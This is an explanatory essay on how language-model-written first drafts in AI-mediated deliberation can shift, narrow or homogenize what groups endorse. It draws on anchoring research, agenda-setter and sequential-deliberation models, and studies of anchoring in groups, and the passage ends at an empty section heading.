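# How a first draft written by a language model shapes what a deliberating group endorses

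## What a first draft can do to a group's decision

When a group has to state a common position, somebody usually writes a version of it before the members have agreed on one. The first draft is the first written version that members see, whoever or whatever wrote it. Committees tend to leave the drafting to a chair or secretary. Mediators build on a draft in Roger Fisher's "single negotiating text" method, revising one document as the parties criticize it. President Jimmy Carter used this method at Camp David in 1978 to broker peace between Israel and Egypt, as Simmons recounts in *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*.

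Since the early 2020s, researchers have used large language models, programs that produce text after training on very large amounts of it, to write the drafts. A model in this role, called an AI mediator, takes in the members' views and writes or revises a group statement, a short text meant to express what the members jointly hold. (An AI facilitator instead takes part in a live discussion by summarizing, asking questions or restating proposals.) Much of the attraction is scale. As Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, no human could combine a thousand written opinions into one statement, but a model in principle can. The worry is that whoever writes the first draft has some power over what the group decides, and that one model may write first drafts for a great many groups.

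### From opinions to an endorsed statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, ran a well-documented version of the procedure with participants in the United Kingdom. They built their system, the Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model. Each member of a group of about five first spent five minutes alone writing a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, giving a position and usually some reasons. Because no draft existed yet, these paragraphs are the best record of what members thought beforehand. The question itself may already have influenced them. In this study, a language model proposed the candidate questions and the researchers vetted them.

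Next, out of the members' sight, one component of the model generates a pool of candidate statements (32 in the 2026 paper's example). A second component predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule applied to the predicted rankings picks what the members will see. The candidates determine which opinions the statement combines, what comes first, which disagreements it mentions and whether it proposes anything definite. If all the candidates lean one way, a vote among them cannot correct the lean. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system had no special mechanism for making the candidates diverse or representative; it only avoided suggesting exactly the same text twice.

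Members then read several candidates, rate how strongly they endorse each one, and rank them. A member who dislikes every candidate can show this in the ratings but still has to rank one first.

The winning candidate goes back to the group, and each member privately writes a critique of it. Readers probably find it easier to object to a sentence on the page than to notice a missing consideration, so omissions would likely survive this stage more often than errors, though this is a guess and not a finding of the study.

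The model revises using the original opinions, the critiques and the first winner, so the second draft depends partly on the first. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a simulation with more rounds, in which a model mediates between artificial lawmakers. The mediator receives the lawmakers' positions in random order and writes several candidate statements of up to 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The lawmakers rate how well each candidate represents them, and the one with the highest average rating goes forward. Every later round uses the same positions, plus all the statements selected so far and the feedback on them. An accidental emphasis in the first round can therefore persist to the last. Feedback can also remove it, and we can't tell from the design alone which happens more often.

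At the end of the 2024 procedure, members rank the revised statements and then choose between the winning revision and the earlier winner. A language model wrote both, and the revision is based on the earlier winner. Members cannot vote for a statement that one of them wrote, or for issuing no statement.

### Anchors and frames

Two mechanisms could give the draft influence at these points. One is anchoring, the pull of a starting value or text on later judgments, which researchers measure by changing the starting point and comparing the results. The textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes the classic demonstration, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median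 estimate was 45 percent among people whose wheel stopped at 65 and 25 percent among those whose wheel stopped at 10.

A wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so any movement toward the number it lands on is a mistake. But if a first draft honestly combines what the members wrote, someone who reads it learns what the others think and may have good reason to move toward it. Movement toward a draft is therefore evidence of influence, but it doesn't establish whether that influence was legitimate.

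Framing is the effect a text has on opinion by making some considerations more prominent than others. Suppose a residents' panel must decide what share of a neighborhood fund should go to parks. Two drafts might both propose 40 percent, one opening with children's health and the other with the cost of upkeep. If comparable panels then endorse different shares, framing can explain the difference, because the starting figure was the same. Real drafts usually differ in both respects, which makes anchoring and framing hard to separate in prose. The same chapter reports that George Quattrone and colleagues randomly gave people an essay for or against the SALT II arms control treaty, and that the essays affected opinions of the treaty. The chapter classifies this as anchoring, but essays also supply arguments, so framing or plain persuasion would have produced the same result.

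### Agreement inside a group and sameness across groups

Within-group convergence means that the views of a group's members move closer together. This may be the purpose of deliberation. Marina Lindell, who studies deliberation, writes that its desirable outcome is normally moderation, in which people with extreme opinions listen to others and find merit in other positions. Convergence differs from moderation because a group can also converge on an extreme. Still, a narrower range of views after a discussion does not by itself show that anything went wrong.

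Homogenization is a separate effect, in which different people or groups produce more similar results than they would have without a shared source. Some political scientists also use the word for movement within a single group. Suppose the members of three panels want, on average, to give 20, 40 and 60 percent of the fund to parks. If each panel talks its internal differences away and endorses exactly its own average, there is complete convergence within each panel but no homogenization across them. If one model instead gives all three panels a draft proposing 40 percent, and they then endorse 26, 40 and 54, the gap between the highest and lowest panels shrinks from 40 points to 28. No panel could detect this, because each sees only its own draft and result.

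Most research on the second effect concerns settings other than deliberation. According to *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers use "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same underlying model, and "outcome homogenization" for the resulting correlation in their decisions and errors. But wording can become more alike without ideas doing the same. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) compared 61,565 public code submissions from 2019 to mid-2026 to contests on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. After the release of ChatGPT, the literal text of the code grew more alike, but Burtch found no comparable narrowing in the contestants' approaches. Burtch attributes this to delegation, arguing that choices people leave to the model converge on common defaults while choices they make themselves stay diverse.

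That evidence is a change in trends over time in computer code, so it suggests only a hypothesis about civic groups. The hypothesis is uncomfortable because members of an AI-mediated group let the model make the first judgment of their common ground, as well as choose the phrasing.

Researchers disagree about how much such sameness matters. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) consider shared algorithms, or monoculture, in fields such as hiring, lending and criminal justice, and conclude that it is less of a problem than critics have supposed. They give more weight to the objection that a monoculture is informationally inferior to a mix of algorithms, but do not think it decisive. The analogous concern for deliberation would be that if fifty panels reach the same conclusion after reading one model's drafts, a government learns less about public opinion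 than it would from fifty independent panels.

### Three separate questions

So whether the draft matters is better split into more specific questions: whether it shifts the direction of the outcome, whether it reduces the spread of outcomes (among the members of a group or among groups), and whether it lowers the coverage of minority views. Coverage is how well a statement represents a given member's opinion, and researchers score it in several ways. A minority view can be a position that few members hold, or an unusual reason for a common position.

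A draft can shift a group's average position, narrow the range of positions, or leave out a member's reasons, and each can happen without the others. Suppose the five members of a panel want to give parks 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 percent of a budget. If each moves up by six points after reading a draft, the average rises to 46 percent and the range stays the same. If they instead move to 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44, the range shrinks from 40 points to 8 while the average stays at 40 percent. Even if nobody's number changes, the statement may still misrepresent a member's view. The member at 40 percent might want the money because the park doubles as a flood basin, while the text justifies 40 percent by children's play alone.

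### The anchoring index

For the question of direction there is a standard measure. In 1995 Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, set out a method for putting a number on anchoring, and later studies use the anchoring index that came from it. Adapted to groups, it reads:

$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{mean outcome after high start} - \text{mean outcome after low start}}{\text{high start} - \text{low start}}$$

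Studies of individual estimates generally use medians, as *An Experimental Study on Anchoring Effect of Consumers' Price Judgment* does. In a hypothetical example, one set of panels receives a draft giving parks 60 percent of the fund, and a comparable set receives a draft giving them 20 percent. The first set settles on 46 percent on average and the second on 34. The outcomes differ by 12 points and the drafts by 40, so the index is 12/40, or 0.3. An index of 0 would mean that the starting figure made no difference, and an index of 1 would mean that the outcomes were as far apart as the drafts. The index for the wheel of fortune is 20/55, or about 0.36. Values usually fall between 0 and 1, but they can be negative if groups react against the draft.

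*Cognitive Biases of Consumers' Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* sets out a one-sided version of the index, which divides the distance between the anchored result and a control group's result by the distance between the anchor and that same control result. If the example also included panels that saw no draft and settled on 36 percent, the high draft would have moved its panels 10 points out of a possible 24, an index of 0.42. The low draft would have moved its panels 2 points out of 16, an index of about 0.13. Most of the influence would therefore have come from the high draft, which can't be seen from the single figure of 0.3.

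A control group that sees no anchor is hard to replace. The study of foodborne disease had no usable estimates from people without an anchor, so it used an official prevalence figure instead. Its index therefore mixes the effect of the anchor with errors people would have made without one. Jacowitz and Kahneman also used their control group to set the anchors, at the 15th and 85th percentiles of its estimates. This put the high and low anchors comparably far from ordinary opinion on every question, so the researchers could pool results across questions.

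To apply the index to group statements, someone first has to place the drafts and outcomes on a common scale. A more serious problem is that an AI mediator ordinarily builds its draft from the members' own opinions. If a panel favors parks, the draft will too, and the panel will go on to endorse spending on parks. The draft and outcome would match even if nobody had read the draft. Using the index therefore requires writing a second, different draft that could have come from the same opinions and randomly assigning which version each group sees.

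### What approval leaves open, and what to compare instead

Studies of AI mediators often report how strongly members endorse the final statement. Endorsement matters because a statement that members reject is not much use to them, but approval figures don't show whether the draft changed the decision. The two sets of panels that settled on 46 and 34 percent might both approve of their statements by 90 percent, even though the draft had moved the decision by 12 points.

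Approval is also a poor guide to spread, because people who still disagree can approve of the same vague text. Tessler and colleagues warn in 2026 that optimizing for endorsement in large groups might yield short, bland statements, though the 2024 experiments found the statements informative in small groups. Members may also endorse a text because they think the process was fair, without sharing the view it expresses. An average rating can hide the low rating that matters for coverage. If four members rate a statement 7 out of 7 and the fifth rates it 2, the mean is still 6.

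Asking members whether the draft swayed them is also an unreliable fix. In an experiment described in *Anchoring and Adjustment*, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale showed estate agents a house with one of several listing prices. The listing price moved the agents' valuations by more than $10,000, yet only one agent in ten named it among their top three considerations.

Comparisons between groups can show how a draft affects a decision, which ratings cannot. Tessler and colleagues' 2024 experiments included groups whose members read each other's opinions without seeing a draft. Comparing against these groups helps separate the effect of a mediated statement from the effect of reading other views, but it cannot show whether a different statement would have led to a different decision.

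Comparing human and machine drafts can show whether machine authorship adds to the influence any first draft has, but only if some groups see just the human draft and others just the machine draft. In the 2024 comparison, one member of each group wrote a rival statement, with a bonus if the group preferred it, but the others saw both statements in the same round. The results therefore show which text people preferred, but not what position a group would have reached with the human text alone.

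Comparing a machine draft with a different one written from the same opinions comes closest to isolating the effect of the draft's content. If the two drafts lean opposite ways, researchers can compute the index. They can also check how well each draft represents each member, to see which members lose coverage rather than only a drop in the average. Testing for homogenization requires a larger study because the unit of analysis is the group. Researchers need many groups working on the same question, some with drafts from one shared model and others with drafts from a variety of writers, and must measure how far apart the groups end up.

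## Formal models of drafting, speaking order and revision

Few experiments change only the draft. In a mathematical model, researchers can easily hold everyone's opinions fixed, swap one starting text for another and see how much of the difference remains at the end. The results depend on how the modeler assumes people behave, so they can't establish how strongly a real group responds to a draft. They are more useful for showing which features of a procedure give the drafter power, and for how long.

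### When the draft is the only proposal

The simplest model, which involves no psychology, comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978). It covers referendums in which officials propose a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If voters reject it, spending reverts to a level the law sets in advance. School districts in Oregon worked roughly like this. Without voter approval, a district could raise only an amount that depended on what it had spent in 1916, and in many districts that amount was zero. Voters who face a year without school money will accept a budget well above the one they would have chosen. The "agenda setter", who controls the proposal, can get more when the fallback is worse for voters.

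The same logic applies to a draft statement. Suppose positions run from 0 to 1, the status quo is 0.9, and the median voter (the one with equal numbers on either side) wants 0.5. Each voter picks the draft or the status quo, whichever is closer to their own position. The median voter is 0.4 away from the status quo, so any draft between 0.1 and 0.9 wins that voter and, with that voter, a majority. A drafter who wants 0.2 therefore gets 0.2. If the status quo were 0.6, the same drafter could get no lower than 0.4.

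A draft at 0.2 passes as easily whether the drafter chose that position on purpose or reached it by accident, perhaps because of a bias in a language model's training.

Romer and Rosenthal assume a single vote, full turnout and a setter who knows what the voters want. Rosenthal (2012) later conceded in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Some of that structure fits AI mediators poorly, since members of a Habermas Machine group have more than a yes-or-no choice. But the system predicts their rankings, which brings it closer to the model's well-informed setter than most human chairs would be. Romer and Rosenthal's voters also have a fall-back that the setter did not write, which the Habermas Machine's final vote doesn't offer.

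More rounds of proposals don't necessarily weaken the setter. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who can keep proposing, tailoring each proposal to whatever the previous votes left in place. Voters foresee this, and the setter cannot make binding promises about later proposals. The setter still gets their favorite outcome in every equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone), whatever the initial default. The result requires a rich set of possible policies, as when a legislature divides money among many recipients.

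Competition between drafters looks like a better safeguard. *Propose or Vote* (2025) analyzes a procedure in which several people can make proposals and the group then votes between them. Every equilibrium has a counterpart in which each proposal lies between its proposer's own position and the median voter's, and a proposer can sometimes beat a rival by moving slightly toward the median. That pressure comes from rivals wanting different things, so a pool of candidate statements from one language model may not supply it, however varied the wording.

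### Revising a text that pulls on its editors

Most groups edit a draft before they vote on it. *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (Fain, Goel and colleagues, 2017) models this as pairs of members taking turns bargaining over the current text. If a pair cannot agree on a change, the text stays as it is. *Anchored Sequential Deliberation* (Tu and Goel, 2026) adds the assumption that the current text also influences the people who edit it. In its example, the professor in a research lab writes the first draft of a shared rule, and random pairs of students then revise it. Large edits take effort and can feel confrontational, so the students ask for smaller changes than they really want.

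Positions again run from 0 to 1. Call the text after the previous round $O_{t-1}$, and the two editors' ideal positions $U$ and $V$. Each editor first shifts toward the text by a fraction $\lambda$, the strength of anchoring, which is at least 0 and less than 1. An editor who wants $U$ therefore argues for $(1-\lambda)U + \lambda O_{t-1}$. The editors then settle on the middle one of three numbers, namely their two shifted positions and the current text. This is what a standard bargaining solution gives on a line. If both editors want to move the text down, it moves as far as the more cautious one will go. If one wants it higher and the other wants it lower, it doesn't move. The two steps combine into one rule:

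$$O_t = (1-\lambda)\,\text{Median}\{U, V, O_{t-1}\} + \lambda\, O_{t-1}$$

With a draft at 0.9, editors at 0.2 and 0.5, and $\lambda = 0.6$, the editor at 0.2 argues for 0.62 and the editor at 0.5 argues for 0.74. The median of 0.62, 0.74 and 0.9 is 0.74, so that becomes the new text. Without anchoring, the same editors would have settled on 0.5. The text moved in the direction both editors wanted, and they might well say they were satisfied, although it is still above both of their ideal positions.

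If the same two editors start from a counterfactual draft at 0.1, they move it only to 0.14 with anchoring and to 0.2 without. The two drafts are 0.8 apart and the anchored results (0.74 and 0.14) are 0.6 apart, so the anchoring index is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The unanchored results (0.5 and 0.2) are still 0.3 apart, which gives an index of 0.375. A first draft therefore influences the outcome even when neither editor feels any pull toward it, because it is what remains if they disagree.

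### How long the first draft lasts

One revision by two people is an extreme case. To find out what happens over many rounds, Tu and Goel imagine running the process twice, with the same editors in the same order but different starting texts. In each round, the gap between the two versions becomes

$$\text{new gap} = \lambda \times \text{old gap} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{the part of the old gap that lies between the two editors}$$

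In the example, the old gap runs from 0.1 to 0.9, a width of 0.8, and the part of it between the editors at 0.2 and 0.5 is 0.3 wide. The new gap is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, as before.

The part between the editors can be zero, so at least a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap remains after each round. On average, no more than half of any gap lies between two randomly chosen editors, so at most a fraction $(1+\lambda)/2$ remains. If one process starts at 0 and the other at 1, their outcomes after $t$ rounds differ on average by at least $\lambda^t$ and at most $((1+\lambda)/2)^t$. For $\lambda = 0.6$ and three rounds, the average difference is between 0.22 and 0.51. Because the drafts started one point apart, the same bounds apply to the anchoring index.

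The upper bound falls below 0.05 after 5 rounds if there is no anchoring, after 14 rounds if $\lambda$ is 0.6, and after 59 if it is 0.9. A process that gives members one or two chances to revise would end long before the bound fell that low.

Where a group falls between the two bounds depends on how divided it is. The draft's influence fades fastest if all members want the same thing, because no part of the gap then lies between any two editors. It fades slowest if half the members want 0 and half want 1, because half of all pairs then consist of one person from each camp, and those pairs don't change the text. This is awkward for AI mediation, because deeply divided groups would most want a mediator, and in this model they also keep the mediator's draft longest.

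In the models above, the drafter intervenes only once. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which an AI edits every message, so its influence is renewed at each step instead of fading. A mediator that writes both the first draft and the revisions probably falls between these two cases.

### Why anchoring can improve the result

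Tu and Goel measure the social cost of a text as the average distance between it and what the members want. They also prove that if the process runs long enough for the first draft to stop mattering, stronger anchoring never raises the expected social cost and can lower it, contrary to the usual worry about anchoring.

This happens because unanchored editors overreact. They move the text all the way to the position of the more cautious of two random people, and the next pair may move it back. Anchored editors take smaller steps, so the text reflects many pairs instead of mostly the last one. It settles near a point where the next pair is expected to move it neither up nor down. If opinions are symmetric around the middle, that point is the median, which also has the lowest social cost.

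With opinions spread evenly from 0 to 1, the long-run social cost is about 14 percent above the minimum without anchoring and 3 to 4 percent above it with anchoring at $\lambda = 0.6$. But Tu and Goel construct a population that anchoring does not help, with about 71 percent of members at one end of the scale and 29 percent at the other. Its long-run cost is about 21 percent above the minimum however strong the anchoring is. This is the worst case for any population, and it matches the bound that Fain and colleagues found for the process without anchoring.

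This theorem is no reassurance to a citizens' panel, which may revise its text only once or twice. Tu and Goel's equations also give the expected social cost after each round. The table applies them to a draft at 0.9 in a population with evenly spread opinions and shows how far that cost exceeds the minimum.

| Revisions so far | Without anchoring | With $\lambda = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 64% |
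| 1 | 30% | 40% |
| 2 | 20% | 26% |
| 3 | 16% | 18% |
| 4 | 15% | 13% |
| Long run | 14% | 3–4% |

Anchoring makes the result worse for the first three revisions and helps after that. It could take more revisions to start helping if the anchoring is stronger or the group is more divided.

Anchoring helps when the first draft is good. If the draft sits exactly at the median, revision can only make it worse. One unanchored revision raises the expected cost to about 8 percent above the minimum, compared with about 1 percent at $\lambda = 0.6$. Over a few rounds, anchoring therefore preserves whatever the drafter produced, including a fair summary of the group. Whether that is welcome depends on how representative the draft was, which is outside this model.

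A text can also be close to members' ideal positions on average and still treat a minority poorly. Suppose a fifth of the members want 1 and everyone else wants 0. The text moves toward 1 only when both editors come from the minority, which happens in 4 percent of rounds, and toward 0 when both come from the majority, which happens in 64 percent. In the long run the text averages about 0.06 regardless of anchoring, well below the 0.2 average of everyone's ideal positions.

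In the long run, anchoring brings panels from the same population closer together, because each settles near the same balance point. In the short run, it also brings panels closer together if they all start from the same draft, because each stays near that draft. A researcher studying homogenization couldn't tell which had happened from the similarity of the final texts alone.

### The advantage of speaking first

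A second family of models involves no written text. Members state their opinions one after another, and the others adjust theirs after each statement. These models are also relevant to drafting, though less directly, because group members see a first draft before responding, just as they hear an opening statement.

*Anchoring in Deliberations* (Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2018) models how speaking order affects what a group agrees on. In the simplest version, the group has to agree on a number, and all members regard each other as equally reliable. Whenever someone speaks, everyone else moves halfway toward the speaker's current number. The group always reaches a consensus, but each speaker's original number counts for half as much as the previous speaker's. In a group of three, the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If the members start at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 and speak in that order, they agree on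 about 0.69. In the reverse order, they agree on about 0.39. The first speaker's weight never falls below one half, however large the group is.

Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy (2025), in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, tested whether the effect also occurs when members rank options instead of choosing a number. They simulated groups of 3 to 99 members, each of whom starts with a random ranking of three options, possibly with ties. Members announce their rankings in turn. After each announcement, the listeners adopt a compromise between their own ranking and the speaker's, using a randomly drawn weight for each speaker. After several rounds, a majority vote on each pair of options determines the group's ranking. The simulation then identifies the member or members whose original ranking is closest to the group's.

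In groups of three, the first speaker's ranking was closest, or tied for closest, in about 54 percent of runs, compared with about 25 percent for ordinary members, who neither spoke first nor carried the most weight. In groups of 26 or more, the figures were 35 to 37 percent for the first speaker and about 8 percent for ordinary members. Carrying the most weight helped more than speaking first in groups of three, where the member with the most weight came closest in 64 percent of runs. In groups of seven, that figure fell to 32 percent, below the first speaker's, and in large groups the advantage of carrying the most weight disappeared.

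In groups of 51, speaking first instead of last brought the final ranking closer to the speaker's own by about 22 percent of the maximum possible distance. The gain was about half that for the second speaker and less than 2 percent for the fourth, and speaking order made no difference after that.

Rafiee Rad and colleagues describe the members as rational, meaning that members make no errors and, when they compromise, change their rankings no more than they have to. The first speaker still gains an advantage, because only that speaker announces an opinion no one else has influenced. The second speaker has already moved toward the first, and the third has moved twice. The last member announces a blend of opinions in which the first speaker's is heavily represented.

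If this explanation is right, collecting private opinions before anyone sees a draft should remove much of the problem among the members. The Habermas Machine collects opinions this way and gives them all to the language model together. The draft is then the first text that everyone reads, and unless it blends the opinions fairly, the few members it leans toward gain the first speaker's advantage.

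The size of the effect depends heavily on how much listeners defer. When the researchers prevented members from giving a speaker more weight than they gave themselves, the average advantage of speaking first fell from about 22 percent of the maximum distance to about 5 percent. A first speaker whom the others ignored completely had no advantage. So the result would apply to a machine-written draft only if members give the draft substantial weight.

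Rafiee Rad and colleagues suggest splitting members into small groups and reshuffling them between rounds, or having members wait longer before they adjust their views. They expect either change to weaken the effect but simulated neither. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad searched for established empirical evidence of the effect in real groups but found only anecdotes and some hints from research on company boards.

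### The missing number

In all of these models, members may be stubborn, but none moves away from a proposal because of who made it. A real member who distrusts AI might do so on learning that a language model wrote the draft. Members in the models also never give reasons, so they can't be persuaded by an argument in the draft or shown a gap in it by a critique.

A single line or a ranking of three options can represent a paragraph of prose only crudely. These models would treat two statements that recommend the same budget for different reasons as identical, so they provide some information about the direction and spread of outcomes but little about coverage. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) comes closer to real drafting. It uses language models to place texts in a space where distance represents difference in meaning, then simulates an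 AI mediator that looks for compromise texts a majority would prefer to the status quo. This allows for more than one dimension, but distances in that space may not match what members would object to.

More importantly, none of this work estimates $\lambda$ for text written by a language model. Tu and Goel chose their linear rule partly because a laboratory study of individual estimates found that anchoring bias grows in proportion to the distance from the anchor, but that study doesn't provide a value of $\lambda$ for group editing. The value for machine-written text could plausibly be higher or lower than for a colleague's draft. Group members can cut a language model's sentences without worrying about offending a colleague, but they may cut less because fluent, apparently neutral text can look more finished than it is.

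This uncertainty matters because, after three rounds, 3 to 27 percent of the gap between opposite drafts survives if $\lambda$ is 0.3, and 73 to 86 percent if it is 0.9. Researchers cannot take $\lambda$ directly from the anchoring index, because the two editors at 0.2 and 0.5 produced an index of 0.375 without any anchoring. To separate anchoring on the draft from the draft's role as the fall-back, a study would need to record what each editor wants before showing them any draft, then compare the actual revision with the one that bargaining alone would have produced.

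## Anchors, frames and group discussion without AI

Psychologists have measured for decades how starting points influence people's judgments. Their experiments can't supply the missing value of $\lambda$, because nearly all of them use a number as the starting point, while a mediator would use prose. But they are relevant to the assumption that everyone shifts toward a starting text by a fixed fraction, and to the hope that discussion will undo the shift.

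### Why a starting number pulls on judgment

Tversky and Kahneman explained their wheel-of-fortune result as insufficient adjustment. On this account, people start at the number they have just seen and, if it seems implausible, move away from it until they reach the first value that seems plausible. If people thought any share of African countries between 25 and 45 percent was plausible, those who started at 65 would stop at 45 and those who started at 10 would stop at 25, which match the medians in the experiment.

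A rival account, the selective accessibility model, explains the effect through memory. As *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* (Bahník and Strack, 2016) describes it, comparing a quantity with an anchor brings to mind information that fits the anchor. Someone who considers whether the share is above or below 65 percent thinks of reasons it might be high, and still has those reasons in mind when making an estimate.

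The two accounts suggest different remedies for a draft that influences a group too much. If people stop adjusting too soon, giving them more time with the draft should help. If the draft affects what they remember, extra time may not help much, and they would need prompting to think of considerations the draft lacks.

Neither account has held up well. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested the prediction about time in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint that was about twice or half the true length. Some had roughly two minutes for 30 rivers, and the others had no time limit. Estimates were on average 1,567 kilometers longer after high hints than after low hints, although the two sets of rivers were about equally long. The time limit did not significantly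 widen that gap. People with the limit finished in a median of 124 seconds, compared with 266 for the others, but they reported feeling hardly any more time pressure, so the test was milder than the researchers intended.

Röseler and colleagues also consider the selective accessibility model falsified, citing failed tests by other researchers. FORRT's catalog entry *The use of category and exemplar knowledge*, which covers one of the studies behind that model, lists a single replication attempt, a failed one from 2019.

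Psychologists can reliably produce anchoring in the classic setup but don't agree on why it happens, so it is hard to predict what effect a paragraph of prose would have. Röseler and colleagues also found that anchoring vanished in the two studies where people answered on a visual scale or chose between two alternatives instead of giving a number. Editing a paragraph is surely even less like typing a number than clicking on a scale is.

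A simpler possibility is that people take the starting value as a hint. *Others' opinions count, but not all of them* (Hysenbelli, Rubaltelli and Rumiati, 2013) notes that when someone else supplies an anchor, people tend to assume that person is telling them something relevant. The researchers asked 137 students in Padua how much they would give to help a child with brain damage. Students who heard nothing about other donors offered €19.46 on average. Those who read that Italians gave an average of €10 offered €22.13, and those who read that the average was €90 offered €32.23.

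This gives an anchoring index of 10.1/80, or about 0.13, well below the 0.36 for the wheel of fortune. The difference between the two anchored groups was borderline statistically significant. Only the high figure clearly changed donations, even though students rated it as less realistic than the low one. In two further experiments, high figures had more effect when they described donations by members of the students' own group than by outsiders.

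If that last finding extends to text, an AI mediator's draft could influence members more than a stranger's proposal with the same content, because they have reason to read the draft as information about their own group. Members who see the model as an outsider might react the opposite way.

### Whether groups do better than individuals

Group discussion does not always correct for an anchor, even though one member may notice what another missed. In three studies of groups making numerical decisions, De Wilde, Ten Velden and de Dreu (2018, *The anchoring-bias in groups*) found that cooperative groups were susceptible to anchors. The effect was weaker when groups were "process accountable", meaning that members expected to justify how they reached the decision, and when members had a competitive motivation.

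De Wilde and colleagues then examined whether the anchor skewed the information that members exchanged or changed their early preferences. They found evidence only that it changed early preferences. This fits the speaking-order simulations by Rafiee Rad and colleagues, in which an opinion gains its advantage by reaching people before they have announced their own.

If drafts work the same way, a facilitator who makes sure every argument is heard may be acting too late, because members' opinions have already shifted. Recording opinions before anyone sees a draft would help more, although members can still change their minds once they read it.

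The result also makes it less obvious why accountability helps. *Motivated information processing and group decision-making (2007)* predicted that groups strongly motivated to understand an issue would base their discussion more on information and less on preferences. But if anchors don't work by distorting the exchange of information, accountability might not weaken them by improving that exchange. Perhaps people who expect to explain themselves think harder about the anchor when they first see it.

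In an experiment in *The effects of group decisions and group-shifts*, the same people made decisions alone after a high or low anchor, then in a group, then alone again. Groups showed anchoring much as individuals did, but discussion moved people's choices further from the anchor than their own earlier decisions. Discussion seems to have reduced the bias but left much of it in place.

Meub and Proeger found in *Are groups 'less behavioral'?* (2016, journal version 2018) that how much groups correct for anchoring depends on the kind of question. Groups showed less anchoring than individuals on factual questions, though they still showed some. On probability estimates and prices, they were as biased as individuals.

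A blog summary of an earlier version, *Meub and Proeger (2014), Are Groups Less Behavioral? (2015)*, gives more detail. Each group had three members, and there were five questions of each kind. Participants earned 5 to 15 euros, depending partly on how well they guessed. Over all 15 questions, the anchoring index was 0.34 for groups and 0.52 for individuals. If those are simple averages, and groups had no advantage on ten of the questions, their index on the five factual ones must have been about 0.54 lower than that of individuals. Group members answered no differently from individuals when asked whether they had noticed a problem with anchoring.

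These results do not contradict those of de Wilde and colleagues. An index of 0.34 is lower than 0.52, but it still means groups given a high anchor ended up well above groups given a low one.

Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) had found similar inconsistency in *Bias in Judgment*, which reviewed comparisons of individuals and groups across judgmental biases and found no clear or general pattern. They analyzed the problem with J. H. Davis's social decision scheme, a 1973 model in which a rule turns the members' initial judgments into the group's judgment. In a group of three, for example, each member might independently have a 60 percent chance of making a certain error. If the majority's answer prevails, the group errs 65 percent of the time, slightly more often than a member alone. If any one member with the right answer can convince the other two, the group errs only when all three do, which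 is 22 percent of the time.

This could explain Meub and Proeger's split results. Somebody in a group may know a fact and be able to show the others why it is right. That is much rarer with a probability or a price, and rarer still when a panel must decide what share of a budget should go to parks. Most questions that groups take to an AI mediator are probably more like those where discussion gave no protection against anchoring.

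Some groups settle on roughly the average of their members' views. Averaging cancels errors that members make independently, but not errors they share, such as a bias toward a draft they have all read. *Anchor Selection and Group Dynamics in Newsvendor Decisions* reports results that fit this pattern, from a standard exercise in which people decide how much stock to order before they know the demand. Groups of three were as inclined to anchor as individuals were, but less prone to error.

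### Members' own views as rival anchors

In most anchoring experiments, people have little idea of the right answer before they see the anchor, but members of a civic panel often arrive with an opinion. Someone who already wants to give parks 30 percent of a fund has that figure as an anchor before reading a draft that proposes 60 percent. Whyte and Sebenius (1997) studied competing anchors in groups and individuals in *The Effect of Multiple Anchors on Anchoring in Individual and Group Judgment*. Later research suggests how such anchors might combine.

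In an experiment from *Judgment in the presence of multiple conflicting anchors*, people who saw both a low and a high anchor gave answers between those of people who saw only one. The anchor they saw first had a disproportionate influence on their answers. If a person's own opinion acts as an anchor, writing it down before seeing a draft, as members of a Habermas Machine group do, should give it some of the first anchor's extra influence.

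A second anchor can also reverse the usual effect of extreme anchors. In three controlled experiments reported in *How Multiple Anchors Affect Judgment*, people saw an anchor paired with another, moderate one. They relied more on the moderate one when the original anchor was extreme, so extreme anchors produced less extreme estimates than moderate anchors did.

So a draft proposing 95 percent for parks might move a member with a moderate opinion less than a draft proposing 65 percent would. This would contradict Tu and Goel's rule that the pull grows in proportion to the distance. A slight lean in a draft could then shift a group further than a blatant one, and members would be less likely to notice it. This is a conjecture, because nobody in these experiments was reading or revising a group statement. Researchers could test it by varying how far a draft departs from members' opinions.

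Rival anchors might also explain some of the differences between group studies. On a factual question, any member of a three-person group may remember a related fact that competes with the experimenter's number, whereas nobody may remember anything relevant to the price of an unfamiliar product. In the stock-ordering experiment, which offered several pieces of information as possible anchors, people did not stick to a single value and tended to choose an anchor closer to the best answer. If rival anchors do explain the differences, how much a group resists a draft depends partly on what its members knew and wanted beforehand, and an AI mediator would have the most influence over groups that have thought least about the issue.

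### Frames, and who takes part in the conversation

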